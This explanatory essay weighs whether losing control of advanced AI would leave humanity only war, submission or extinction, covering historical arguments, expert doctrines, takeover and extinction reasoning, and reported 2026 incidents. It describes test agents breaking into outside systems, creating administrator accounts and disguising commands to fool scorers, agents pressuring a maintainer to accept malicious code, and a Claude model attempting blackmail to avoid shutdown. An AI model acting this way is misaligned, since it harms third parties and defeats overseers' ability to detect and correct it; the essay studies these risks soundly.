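# Whether losing control of advanced AI would leave humanity only war, submission or extinction

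## The claim and the premises it needs

Computer scientists, philosophers and, more recently, scholars of international relations discuss the possibility that people could build artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than themselves and lose control of it. They disagree about how likely this is and what would follow. One bleak view is that humanity would have to fight the AI, submit to it or die out. That view combines separate claims about technology, motives, bargaining and freedom, and a person can accept some of them while rejecting the rest.

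*Loss of control* means a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. It can be temporary. If an AI agent copies itself onto rented servers and engineers take a week to find and delete the copies, they lose control for a week. If they never manage it, the loss is permanent. A *misaligned* AI has aims that differ from those its developers intended. If developers reward a coding system for writing software that passes a set of tests, and it learns to rewrite the tests, the system is misaligned, but they haven't lost control of it as long as they can retrain it. *Superintelligence* means an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task, including planning and strategy. Its advantage over people in engineering, diplomacy and war would be roughly like a chess engine's advantage over a grandmaster.

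*Takeover* means that AI systems seize effectively all power without human consent, as would happen if the systems running the world's drones, banks and power stations all stopped taking orders on the same day. *Disempowerment* is broader. It means that people lose the ability to shape their own future, whether or not anyone dies. It would include a world where everyone lived comfortably, but ministries and firms everywhere had handed every important decision to AI and voters could no longer change course. *Submission* means obeying an AI because resistance would fail. *Extinction* means the death of every human.

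Some people expect trouble even from a machine with a harmless-sounding goal because of *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. A system built to prove theorems and one built to sell shoes would both achieve more with more computers and money, and neither could pursue its goal after someone switched it off. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that arguments of this kind resemble neorealism, a school of international relations theory in which states seek power and security largely regardless of their other aims.

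### Paths and end states

War, submission and extinction are an odd set, because war is a process and the other two are possible outcomes. A war between people and an AI could end in submission, extinction, a human victory or a truce, so answering "war" leaves the outcome open.

Losing control is also distinct from what follows it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes a post by the researcher David Dalrymple, who estimated that an irrecoverable loss of control was one to five years away and human extinction ten to twenty years away. By those estimates, people would live for at least five years in a world they no longer controlled, and the three-outcome view needs an account of what could happen during that time.

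The table pairs three paths with five end states. Each cell describes a conceivable case but does not estimate how likely it is.

| End state | Violent path | Negotiated path | Gradual path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control regained | People destroy or capture the hardware the AI runs on | The AI accepts correction in exchange for something it wants | People notice the drift and take decisions back |
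| Power shared | A stalemate ends in a truce | Both sides divide resources and respect each other's rights | AI systems slowly gain legal and political standing beside people |
| Dependence | War ruins human industry and survivors live off AI-run supplies | People trade away functions for services and cannot take them back | People leave the economy to AI until they can no longer run it |
| Subjugation | The AI wins and rules the survivors | People surrender on terms | Systems that people rely on come to issue orders nobody can refuse |
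| Extinction | The AI wins and kills everyone | People disarm under a deal and the AI breaks it | AI uses of land and energy crowd out human ones until nobody is left |

The three-outcome view calls the end state of subjugation "submission". If war is only a path to an outcome, the view is that only the last two rows can happen, and a defender has to rule out the other nine cells. If war is itself an outcome, the view is weaker than it sounds, because a war that people win would also fit it. The dependence row is hard to classify because some people would call it submission and others would not, and the facts about the AI may not settle the disagreement.

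### Four premises

To rule out the first three rows, a defender needs four premises:

1. Control, once lost, cannot be regained.
2. The AI's aims are incompatible with human survival or human freedom.
3. No agreement between people and the AI would hold.
4. Being weaker than the AI always amounts to submission.

The claim fails if any one of these premises is false. Without the first, people might shut the system down after a bad month or year. Without the second, a much stronger AI might protect people or take no interest in them. The second premise can hold even if the AI hates no one. The Singularity Institute, a research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dismissed the "robot rebellion" as science fiction and argued that the danger came from competition for scarce resources. The third premise rules out settlements that would leave both sides better off than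 fighting, and the fourth rules out every arrangement in which people live freely enough alongside a party that could defeat them.

The fourth premise can make the second and third hardly matter. If every state in which the AI is stronger counts as submission, then so does life under a kindly guardian or beside an AI that keeps its treaties. The claim would then be true mostly by definition, and people couldn't use it to predict whether they would live in a labour camp or in comfort. The claim needs all four premises to work as a forecast of how people would actually live.

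The claim is also about what is possible, so a single realistic exception would refute it, even if extinction remained by far the most likely result. Refuting it would therefore offer little reassurance. If someone gives each of the four premises an 80% chance of being true and treats them as independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The premises probably are not independent, because an AI able to defeat every attempt at recovery would also have less reason to keep a bargain. With the same 80% for each premise, the chance that all four hold could then be as high as 80%.

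### Butler, Turing and Good

Much of this argument is older than the computer. In June 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler, under the name Cellarius, sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He applied Darwin's theory to machinery and predicted that people would become to machines what the horse and the dog are to people. He thought people would probably be better off for it, because they and the machines would depend on each other. Machines need people to build, feed and repair them, so a world without humans would leave the machines "as badly off or even worse". He saw that this argument would fail if machines ever learned to reproduce without help, but he thought that a remote prospect.

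But Butler then wrote that the machines were gaining ground every day and that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them". If such a war was impossible, he argued, that proved human servitude had already begun. The letter is partly a joke (it discusses courtship between steam engines), but it presents war and submission as rival options and even includes a version of the fourth premise. It doesn't include the threat of extinction, because on Butler's account the machines have every reason to keep people alive. In *Erewhon*, his 1872 novel that develops these ideas, humans won the war long ago by destroying most of their machines.

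Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, took up the other half of Butler's thought. He argued that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control", in the way that *Erewhon* mentions. Turing predicted a takeover but did not specify in this passage what the machines would do with their control.

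In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism that later writers rely on. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". If that condition held, people could stay in charge of a far cleverer machine because it helped them to, a possibility that the three-outcome view leaves out.

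Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk whom Amadori and colleagues quote, made a claim closer to the three-outcome view. He argued that AI could defeat humanity in the literal sense that "we could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". His list includes extinction and submission but has containment in place of war. His claim is about AI systems' power, meaning what they could do if something pointed them toward that goal. The second premise, about their aims, needs a separate argument.

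### Who holds which premise today

The "triple risk" in the title by Rendall and colleagues refers to three dangers of a race between the United States and China: a rival may get ahead, the race may set off a war, and humanity may lose control of AI altogether. The war would be between states, and possibly nuclear. The three-outcome view overlaps only with the third risk, under which a superintelligence that escaped human control "might itself become the hierarch", the role that a dominant state would otherwise fill.

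They are blunt about whether people could win control back. They compare the hope of controlling a superintelligence determined to resist with the idea that small children could control an adult, and they hold that the only chance to stop it would come before it reached that level. This is the first premise with a time limit, so it doesn't cover an AI that escapes while still weaker than its pursuers. They are much less sure of the second premise. They think it "remains uncertain" whether the aims of a superintelligence would conflict with human ones, and they call none of their scenarios a foregone conclusion.

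Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines, which differ mainly on the first two premises. Adherents of the *dominance doctrine* expect superintelligence soon and expect its makers to control it, which would give those makers overwhelming power over everyone else. Adherents of the *extinction doctrine* also expect superintelligence soon, but they expect humans to permanently lose control of it and its goals to be incompatible with human life or freedom. Adherents of the *replacement doctrine* think AI will take over many human jobs without upending states or economies, so the question hardly arises for them.

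Despite its name, the extinction doctrine includes futures in which people survive under permanent subjugation. Amadori and colleagues justify the name by saying that extinction is the most common prediction and that the alternatives are similar in magnitude and just as irrevocable. That may be a fair judgement of how bad the outcomes are, but the name combines extinction and subjugation, which the table lists separately. Their account of the doctrine also goes from lost control to incompatible goals to catastrophe, with no step about whether humans and the AI might reach an agreement.

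Amadori and colleagues report that virtually all experts who think superintelligence is feasible in the near term expect it to be uncontrollable unless someone first solves alignment, the problem of giving AI the intended aims. This claim deserves some caution because their evidence is a collection of quotations, with no count of who agrees, and two of the four authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence. There is little agreement about the risk of extinction, a later step in the argument. In the conference version of the paper, they reprint estimates of 0% from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, 10 to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (who included deliberate misuse), and over 95% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject.

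Numbers so far apart suggest that people are reasoning from different premises, and Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to identify those premises. They took 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show, and used several language models to extract the guests' conclusions about AI's risks and the premises behind them. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a definition, a causal belief or a value. The study then paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments and marked where the two contradicted each other. On existential risk there were 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. Of the disagreements that did not derive from another disagreement, 40% concerned causes, 26% concerned forecasts and only 11% concerned values.

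LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, one of the pairs that Koçak and colleagues examine in detail, disagree on the first premise. Yampolskiy likens permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and holds that existential risks allow no second chance. LeCun expects capability to arrive gradually, with countermeasures keeping pace and many well-behaved AI systems available to contain a bad one. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast the technology will move and whether its failures are recoverable. Evidence could in principle bear on either question.

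The second premise also has many defenders on the podcast. In 14 chains of argument, 12 speakers argue that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for humans. In six optimistic chains, speakers argue that because people design AI, whereas evolution shaped animals, AI would lack the drives that might set it against its makers. In ten more chains, ten speakers deny that there is any credible near-term path to superintelligence. These counts describe what guests on one show chose to argue, so they are a poor guide to opinion in the field. Another weakness is that three quarters of the conclusions rest on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the models inferred, though two human reviewers who checked 200 chains had no reservations about 196 of them.

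None of the leading mechanisms for existential risk that Koçak and colleagues describe depends on whether people could make a deal with an AI, or on whether living beside a stronger AI must mean submission. The third and fourth premises seem to get much less attention than the first two, though the three-outcome view needs them.

*How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström, has the same gap. It lists no way for people to recover after a misaligned superintelligence has escaped, or to live on beside it. Häggström thinks there is a real risk that AI wipes out humanity by the early 2030s or sooner, but insists that he is not predicting it. He sorts the happier futures into three groups. Technical obstacles may stall AI before it can overpower people, alignment may turn out to be easy, or governments may halt the race. He grants that the groups are not cleanly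 separate, since a delay might, for example, give researchers time to solve a moderately hard alignment problem. All three work by keeping a misaligned superintelligence from arising.

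## Whether an AI that escapes can be brought back under control

People use the word "escape" for three events. In a *breach*, an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set, such as when a coding agent opens files it has no permission to read. In an *escape from the developer*, the system runs somewhere its developer cannot stop it, perhaps on servers it rented with stolen money, but the company that owns those servers can still switch them off. In a *complete escape*, no company, government or alliance can find all the copies or shut down the machines they run on.

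The first premise, that control once lost cannot be regained, holds only if an AI escapes completely and stays free. A breach or an escape from the developer is at most a partial loss of control, because somebody can still shut the system down. In the summer of 2026, two AI companies and a government institute disclosed serious breaches, but in each case the organisation testing the models could switch off the computers running them.

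### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software when run as agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI had set up the tests to keep the agents off the internet, but on 8 July some of them got online through a flaw in shared software. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

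Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that roughly 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given unsolvable tasks because of an error in the test, so they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how that scorer worked.

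Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew of its part in it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had reached any OpenAI data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's systems, and on 20 July, twelve days after the agents first got online, OpenAI connected this activity to the intrusion. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

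By then the attack was over, having wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many ended at once. On 20 July OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and they blocked the test from running. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down everything using the family of unreleased research models behind most of the attack. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model responsible and of models derived from it. It then found another saved version from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July. Finding and turning off every copy on OpenAI's own systems had taken nine days.

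OpenAI had missed earlier chances to act. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alert led responders to similar activity, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had knocked the shared software offline, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over it. Staff took the system down, closed the gaps they had found and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet by another route the next day.

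### Anthropic's review and the British tests

OpenAI's first announcement, on 21 July, prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up error had given it to them, and they mostly treated these systems as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, Claude got into a database holding several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. In another, Claude published malicious software on a public registry, and it ran on 15 real systems before the registry removed it after about an hour.

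The earliest of these runs took place in April, about three months before anyone noticed. Two of the three organisations had not detected the activity when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. Nobody intervened in any of the six runs, because neither Anthropic nor the partner that supplied the tests knew the connection was open. An unreleased research model stopped on its own once it had evidence that its target was real. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, reached the same conclusion in four runs but carried on.

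Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI incident database entry whose summary is machine-written, also lists a temporary halt in AI training. Anthropic regards the episode as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it is judging its own product. It was arranging an independent review with METR when it published.

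The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found its own breach much sooner. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber test across seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented several online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and none tried to break out of the sealed environment that separated them from its other systems.

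The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July AISI's security staff got an alert about unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI then stopped all related evaluations and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models.

### What recovery depended on

Stopping the agents was fairly easy once people knew what was happening, because people owned the computers and supplied the power. Finding out was much harder. AISI took three days, OpenAI twelve days and Anthropic about three months, and none of them did so through monitoring built to watch the agents as they worked. AISI's alert came from general network security. OpenAI's alert concerned activity on its own systems that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic investigated only because a competitor had published bad news. AISI concedes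 that several of the agents' attempts nearly succeeded, and that alert people stopped them where no dependable technical barrier would have.

Wijk and colleagues also found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran. The disguises were small in scale and aimed at the scorer, but human investigators read the same transcripts and could be misled too.

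Recovery was also easier because the systems made mistakes. The agents at OpenAI disguised their commands to evade a transcript check that, as far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never put in place. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing malicious software would be wrong if the internet were real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems around it showed a date in 2026.

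None of the three organisations faced an AI that was trying to avoid being shut down. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as a by-product of their attempts to solve the tests, and Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. But shutting down agents did not always undo what they had done. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator rights. At AISI, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

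People would lose most of these advantages against a superintelligence. It would make such mistakes too rarely, if at all, for people to rely on them. It could probably avoid detection too, since a system that plans better than its overseers would predict which actions set off alarms and could delay them. If its aims required it to keep running, it would also resist shutdown.

An escaped AI would find it hardest to end its dependence on people for hardware and power. To do without people altogether, it would need robots or other machines that could run power stations, make chips and repair both. Building these would take time even for a very capable planner, and in the meantime people could in principle cut the power. But the AI might be safe from human workers without replacing them if nobody knew which data centres it was using, or if people depended on it too heavily to switch it off,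 as can happen when control is lost gradually.

### Whether AI systems could keep themselves running

To survive an escape from its developer, an AI would have to get hold of computers, copy itself onto them, pay or steal to keep them running, and repeat this whenever someone shut a copy down. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models' success rate on simplified versions of these self-replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The report covers models released up to October 2025, so the 60% probably understates what the models of late 2026 can do.

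An AI with a 60% success rate on test tasks could have a much lower chance of surviving in the wild. If, for illustration, survival took five steps and the AI had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all five about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 80%. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because a defence that stops one would probably stop many others, but the 2026 incidents involved far more than 20 agents.

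METR published a report in May 2026 that drew on the cooperation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to SuanNi's summary in *Can AI Go Rogue?*, the report found that AI agents could secretly start limited "rogue deployments", in which they run without the company's permission, but that these would collapse under thorough investigation. The July intrusion fits this finding, since the agents kept up unauthorised activity for days and it ended for good once OpenAI investigated properly. But OpenAI had already investigated on 27 June and 5 July without ending it, so how reassuring the finding is depends largely on what counts as a thorough investigation.

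Running commands on 41 of another company's machines is also very different from running a large AI model on them. A model needs its weights, the very large file of numbers that defines it, and usually a lot of specialised chips. An agent that sends instructions from its developer's data centre stops when the developer turns it off. Anthropic states that none of its models copied itself out, and OpenAI was able to lock away the weights of its research models on its own storage.

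### Countering an AI that has already spread

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American policy research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) assessed three responses to an AI that had got its weights out and copied itself around the world. The United States could conceivably take each of them alone and at short notice: damaging electronics with nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the global internet, or releasing specialised AI tools to crowd out or hunt down the rogue system. Vermeer concluded that none was likely to be reliable.

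Two of the three would also do great harm to people. The explosions could wreck the power and communication systems that people would need to keep fighting the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for a first strike. Vermeer doubts that they would disable the AI. An internet shutdown would disrupt finance, public safety and other essential services, and it would probably be incomplete. Even if it worked, it would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without the internet to coordinate their work. Vermeer considers specialised AI tools more promising and less destructive, but they remain speculative, and people could lose control of them too. He argues for planning with other countries before any crisis, and above all for preventing one.

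His conclusions are bleak partly because he looked only at measures with global reach. He left out local ones, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and any attempt to deter, coerce or persuade the AI. He notes that local power cuts would probably be better than a nuclear pulse where authorities can identify specific targets. The paper gives good reason to think that reversing a complete escape would be extremely damaging, but it doesn't establish that the escape would be permanent.

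Identifying the targets may be the harder part. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need. In July 2026, the company whose agents had attacked Hugging Face did not know for several days that they had done so.

Some researchers are more hopeful about defence. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses another RAND paper, which expresses optimism that engineers can design practical safeguards to protect American infrastructure even from a hostile superintelligence. If they could, people might not need to recapture an escaped AI, because it would be unable to do much damage. The post describes this as difficult in its title, and nobody has been able to test such defences against a superintelligence.

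### How far the incidents count against the premise

Taken literally, the first premise is false if "control" includes partial control, because in July 2026 OpenAI failed to restrain hundreds of agents for days and then shut them all down. A defender can fairly reply that the premise was always about much stronger systems, but this narrows it to the claim that people could never regain control of an AI that is more capable than they are, hides from them and resists.

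The incidents are very weak evidence for or against that narrower claim, because both those who think a superintelligence would be impossible to recapture and those who disagree would expect people to beat the agents of 2026. The record is also biased because it contains only the breaches that somebody noticed, and six of Anthropic's runs went unnoticed for weeks or months.

One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. Although this is a guess, it is a reason not to treat each contained incident as a good sign for humanity.

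The incidents do bear on an AI that escapes while it is still weaker than the people looking for it. If Rendall and colleagues are right about the time limit, regaining control depends on how quickly people notice and act. The agents in these incidents weren't becoming more capable after they escaped, and a delay of twelve days or three months did limited damage. An AI that spent the same three months improving itself, in the way Good described, might be much more capable by the time anyone went looking for it.

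## How an AI indifferent to people could cause extinction

If an AI far more capable than people escaped completely and stayed free, their fate would depend largely on what it was trying to achieve. The best-known argument that everyone would die doesn't assume that the AI hates anyone. It assumes only that the AI's goals give people no weight, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. The AI's final goals, meaning the things it pursues for their own sake, don't include keeping people alive.
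2. Nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy, so the AI keeps acquiring both.
3. People use matter and energy that the AI could use. They might also interfere with it or build a rival AI.
4. The AI is powerful enough to overcome human resistance.
5. People therefore die, either as a side effect of the AI's expansion or because it removes them as a threat.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a leading defender of this conclusion. In *The Problem* (2024, revised December 2025), MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding and methods. It holds that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, and that these would very probably be the wrong ones. It also thinks a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent this outcome.

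As evidence that AI would become powerful enough, MIRI cites how quickly computers have overtaken people at tasks once they could do them at all. In three days, AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from knowing nothing about the game to outplaying every human, without studying any human games. Go is a weak guide to the speed of progress elsewhere, because a program can play itself millions of times quickly and cheaply, while feedback from factories and wars is slow and expensive. But the argument requires only that AI overtake people by a wide margin at some point.

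### Three causes of death

An AI might kill people to take or keep power. Its industry might grow until the Earth could no longer support human life. Or it might be hostile and value human deaths for their own sake. The argument from indifference relies only on the first two, and either would cause extinction if it reached everyone.

In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky explains why an AI would not need to be hostile to people to defeat them. The chess computer Deep Blue aimed for checkmate in the sense that it calculated which moves would lead there, and it didn't need a human-like desire to win. Karnofsky then imagines an AI assistant asked to buy a great television at a great price. Lying to a seller or hacking a shop's website could be a good move in that "game", and the assistant could do either without malice. If an AI's aim were ambitious enough,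 defeating humanity could also be a good move.

Killing for power would make most sense early on, while people could still fight back. Environmental destruction could come much later and involve no decision about people. An AI that wanted enormous amounts of energy might surround the Sun with solar collectors, and the Earth would freeze. Nobody knows whether such a project is feasible, but ordinary factories could also ruin the climate if the AI built enough of them and ignored the heat and fumes.

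Critics often object that the rest of the universe holds far more energy than the Earth, so an AI could go elsewhere. The argument's defenders answer that an AI that didn't care about people would also use the Earth's resources, as long as they were worth more to it than what it would use up collecting them.

The gain might be very small, though. Burning every living thing on a square metre of land would give the AI a one-time gain on the order of ten days of the sunlight that falls there. Defenders reply that even a short head start could matter to an AI trying to reach distant galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range. That may be true, but a gain this small would only be decisive for an AI with practically no reason to leave living things alone.

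### Whether the goal has to be open-ended

An AI can want some resources without wanting all of them. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) associates the drive to control everything with *utility maximisers*. A utility maximiser gives every outcome a score and always takes the action with the highest expected score. Two maximisers can conflict even when their goals are compatible. If one wants everything to be red and the other wants everything to be a cube, a world of red cubes would satisfy both, but each would still want the energy the other was using.

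Grace notes that some utility functions don't lead to this behaviour, because they are easy to satisfy or cover only the near future. Suppose an AI's only goal is to prove one theorem, and it scores the outcome 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Once it is 99.9% sure that its proof is correct, taking all the computers in the world could raise its expected score by at most 0.001. If taking them meant risking a war that might destroy the proof, the AI would probably leave them alone. If it could take them without risking or giving up anything, a strict maximiser would still do so for that small gain. A limited goal therefore protects people less once an AI has already defeated everyone. A short time horizon probably protects them better, since an AI whose goals covered only the next hour would gain nothing from decades of industrial growth.

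Grace's more important objection is that real AI systems may not be utility maximisers. Strict maximisation takes more computation than any physical system could do, so every real agent is what she calls a *pseudo-agent*, which pushes towards a goal in many situations but doesn't seize every opportunity to advance it. A thermostat is a very weak pseudo-agent. A much more capable system might use forecasts and clever plans to try to make Walmart profitable, but never consider manipulating every shopper's brain. Grace thinks customers would often prefer such systems, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. But she also thinks people are already alarmingly close to utility maximisers, even though they may not be far along the range from thermostats to perfect maximisers.

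Grace sketched one future in 2022 in which most demand was for systems that turn one thing into another, such as text into pictures, without trying to change the world. That future looks less likely now that companies build agents to carry out long tasks. She also hoped that weaker pseudo-agents wouldn't find routes their developers hadn't foreseen, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did. Their main aim was narrow, though, because they were trying to learn how a test was scored. To be dangerous in the way the argument describes, an AI needs a more lasting aim that keeps giving it uses for more resources after it has done what its developers asked.

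### Whether people would count for nothing

The argument's defenders concede that it covers only what would follow if an AI were indifferent to people, and that the indifference needs separate support. Much of that support comes from how developers train AI. Karnofsky describes a system that learns by trial and error from human ratings. It could learn to answer honestly or to give whatever answer the judge will believe. Both strategies score equally well when the judge is right, but the second scores better when the judge is wrong, so training favours deception. Karnofsky assumes that developers take no specific countermeasures, and even then the example shows only that an AI might end up with unintended aims. An AI that wanted good ratings from people would have a strange and possibly dangerous interest in people, but it wouldn't be indifferent to whether any existed.

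Grace doubts that small errors in an AI's values would be disastrous. People's values differ too, and an AI's might fall within the range people already live with. She compares learning values to learning faces. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, but image generators trained on many photographs almost never do. An AI trained on many examples of what people care about might likewise leave out very little.

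The comparison is encouraging, but an image generator only has to produce a face. An AI could predict what people value very accurately without valuing it, much as a good con artist understands what the victim wants. Grace also grants that a system that only pretended to share its trainers' goals could have almost any other goals.

Some critics of MIRI's view argue that a superintelligence couldn't keep a pointless goal. To improve itself, it would have to tell good changes from bad ones, and they think it would use the same judgement to see that covering the planet in paperclips achieves nothing worthwhile. This seems to confuse judging what serves a goal with judging whether the goal is worthwhile. An AI could be excellent at judging whether a change to its code would produce more paperclips without having any standard by which making paperclips is a waste of time.

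### Whether removing a threat means killing

Even an AI that saw people as a threat might have gentler options than killing them. Critics of the threat-removal argument point out that people protect themselves from dangerous animals with fences and from other states with treaties, and that a superintelligence would have even more options. It could confine people, or take away a few of their abilities and otherwise leave them alone.

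Soares and other defenders of the argument answer that watching people could take more resources than killing them. People who had built one superintelligence might build another. To prevent this without killing them, the AI would have to detect every serious attempt while clever people tried to evade its surveillance.

The comparison is simple enough to write down. Let K be the one-off cost of killing everyone, w the yearly cost of watching them, T the number of years, p the chance that surveillance fails and L the loss if it does. An AI that gave people no weight, and treated costs now and later alike, would prefer killing if

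K < wT + pL.

Over a million years, even a tiny yearly loss adds up. But the inequality doesn't settle the question, because K, w and p would all shrink as people grew weaker. A population that could no longer fight would be easier to kill but would also need less watching.

Restraint may also be easier for an AI than it sounds. Training a powerful AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which very few factories can make. An AI that controlled those factories, which it would probably want for its own use anyway, would have blocked the most likely route to a rival. It could then leave people with farms, hospitals and perhaps even simple computers.

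People would also have trouble building a dangerous rival once the first superintelligence was well established, since it could improve itself faster than they could build a competitor from scratch. The threat of a rival would be greatest soon after the AI appeared, when it was least sure of winning a fight. An AI might therefore reasonably strike early to prevent a rival, but it would have much less reason to kill people for that purpose once it had defeated them.

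### The dispute over *AI Survival Stories*

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne try to put the burden of proof on people who expect humanity to survive. They describe four ways it might survive. Scientific obstacles could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people could ban the research. If extremely powerful AI did arrive, its goals might give it no reason to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that had such a reason. The paper uses "destroy" broadly, to include near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, as well as the death of everyone.

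Cappelen and colleagues say an AI's goals could save humanity without the AI being a moral saint. It might care only about obscure mathematics, or fly off into space and leave people on Earth. They call this "AI indifference", which is confusing because the argument for extinction also relies on indifference. In that argument, an AI whose final goals ignore people may still have a practical reason to kill them. Cappelen and colleagues are describing an AI that has no such reason.

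They give four reasons to doubt that such an AI would be the usual result:

- Companies will train AI workers to serve their own interests, which often conflict with other people's.
- AI systems will compete with people for scarce resources and may resist human control.
- If a harmless AI did leave for space, the laboratories would go back to work and build one they could use.
- Existing methods of giving AI the intended goals are unimpressive.

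*Defending Alignment*, Svarc's reply in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, argues that these points don't pose a serious challenge, because conflict doesn't entail destruction. Nation states favour some people over others and often fight, but we can't infer from this alone that they will destroy humanity. Instrumental convergence implies that many agents will seek some power, but not how much they will seek or what they would give up to get it. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always seek more. To get from conflict to destruction, Svarc argues, Cappelen and colleagues needed to defend the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of goals, seeking power is an AI's best option even if it destroys humanity, and they hadn't done so.

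In their published reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept much of this. They meant only to lower the estimated chance that AI's goals would be safe, not to prove that those goals would be fatal. But they don't find the comparison with states reassuring. States keep the peace partly by deterring each other, which works only if they are roughly equal in strength, and people may have no way to deter a vastly stronger AI. They add that people might treat AI systems harshly, repeatedly replacing them with newer models and frustrating most of their goals. A desire for self-preservation would be more dangerous in those systems than in ones that people treated well.

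Svarc also criticised Cappelen and colleagues' evidence about alignment methods. They had cited a list of almost 100 failures, about half of which predated the training method they were criticising. They responded with newer examples, including a Claude model that attempted to blackmail its supervisor to avoid shutdown. These examples are more relevant because they involve recent, advanced models. They show that an AI can act against its developers, but they are weak evidence of how much power it would want if nobody were trying to replace it.

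Svarc is right that the original argument is missing a step, and the reply about deterrence supplies only part of it. An AI that people couldn't deter would have little to fear from them, so it would have less reason to remove them as a threat. It would still have a reason to remove them if they competed with it for resources. The strength of that reason depends on how much the AI wants and whether it cares about people at all.

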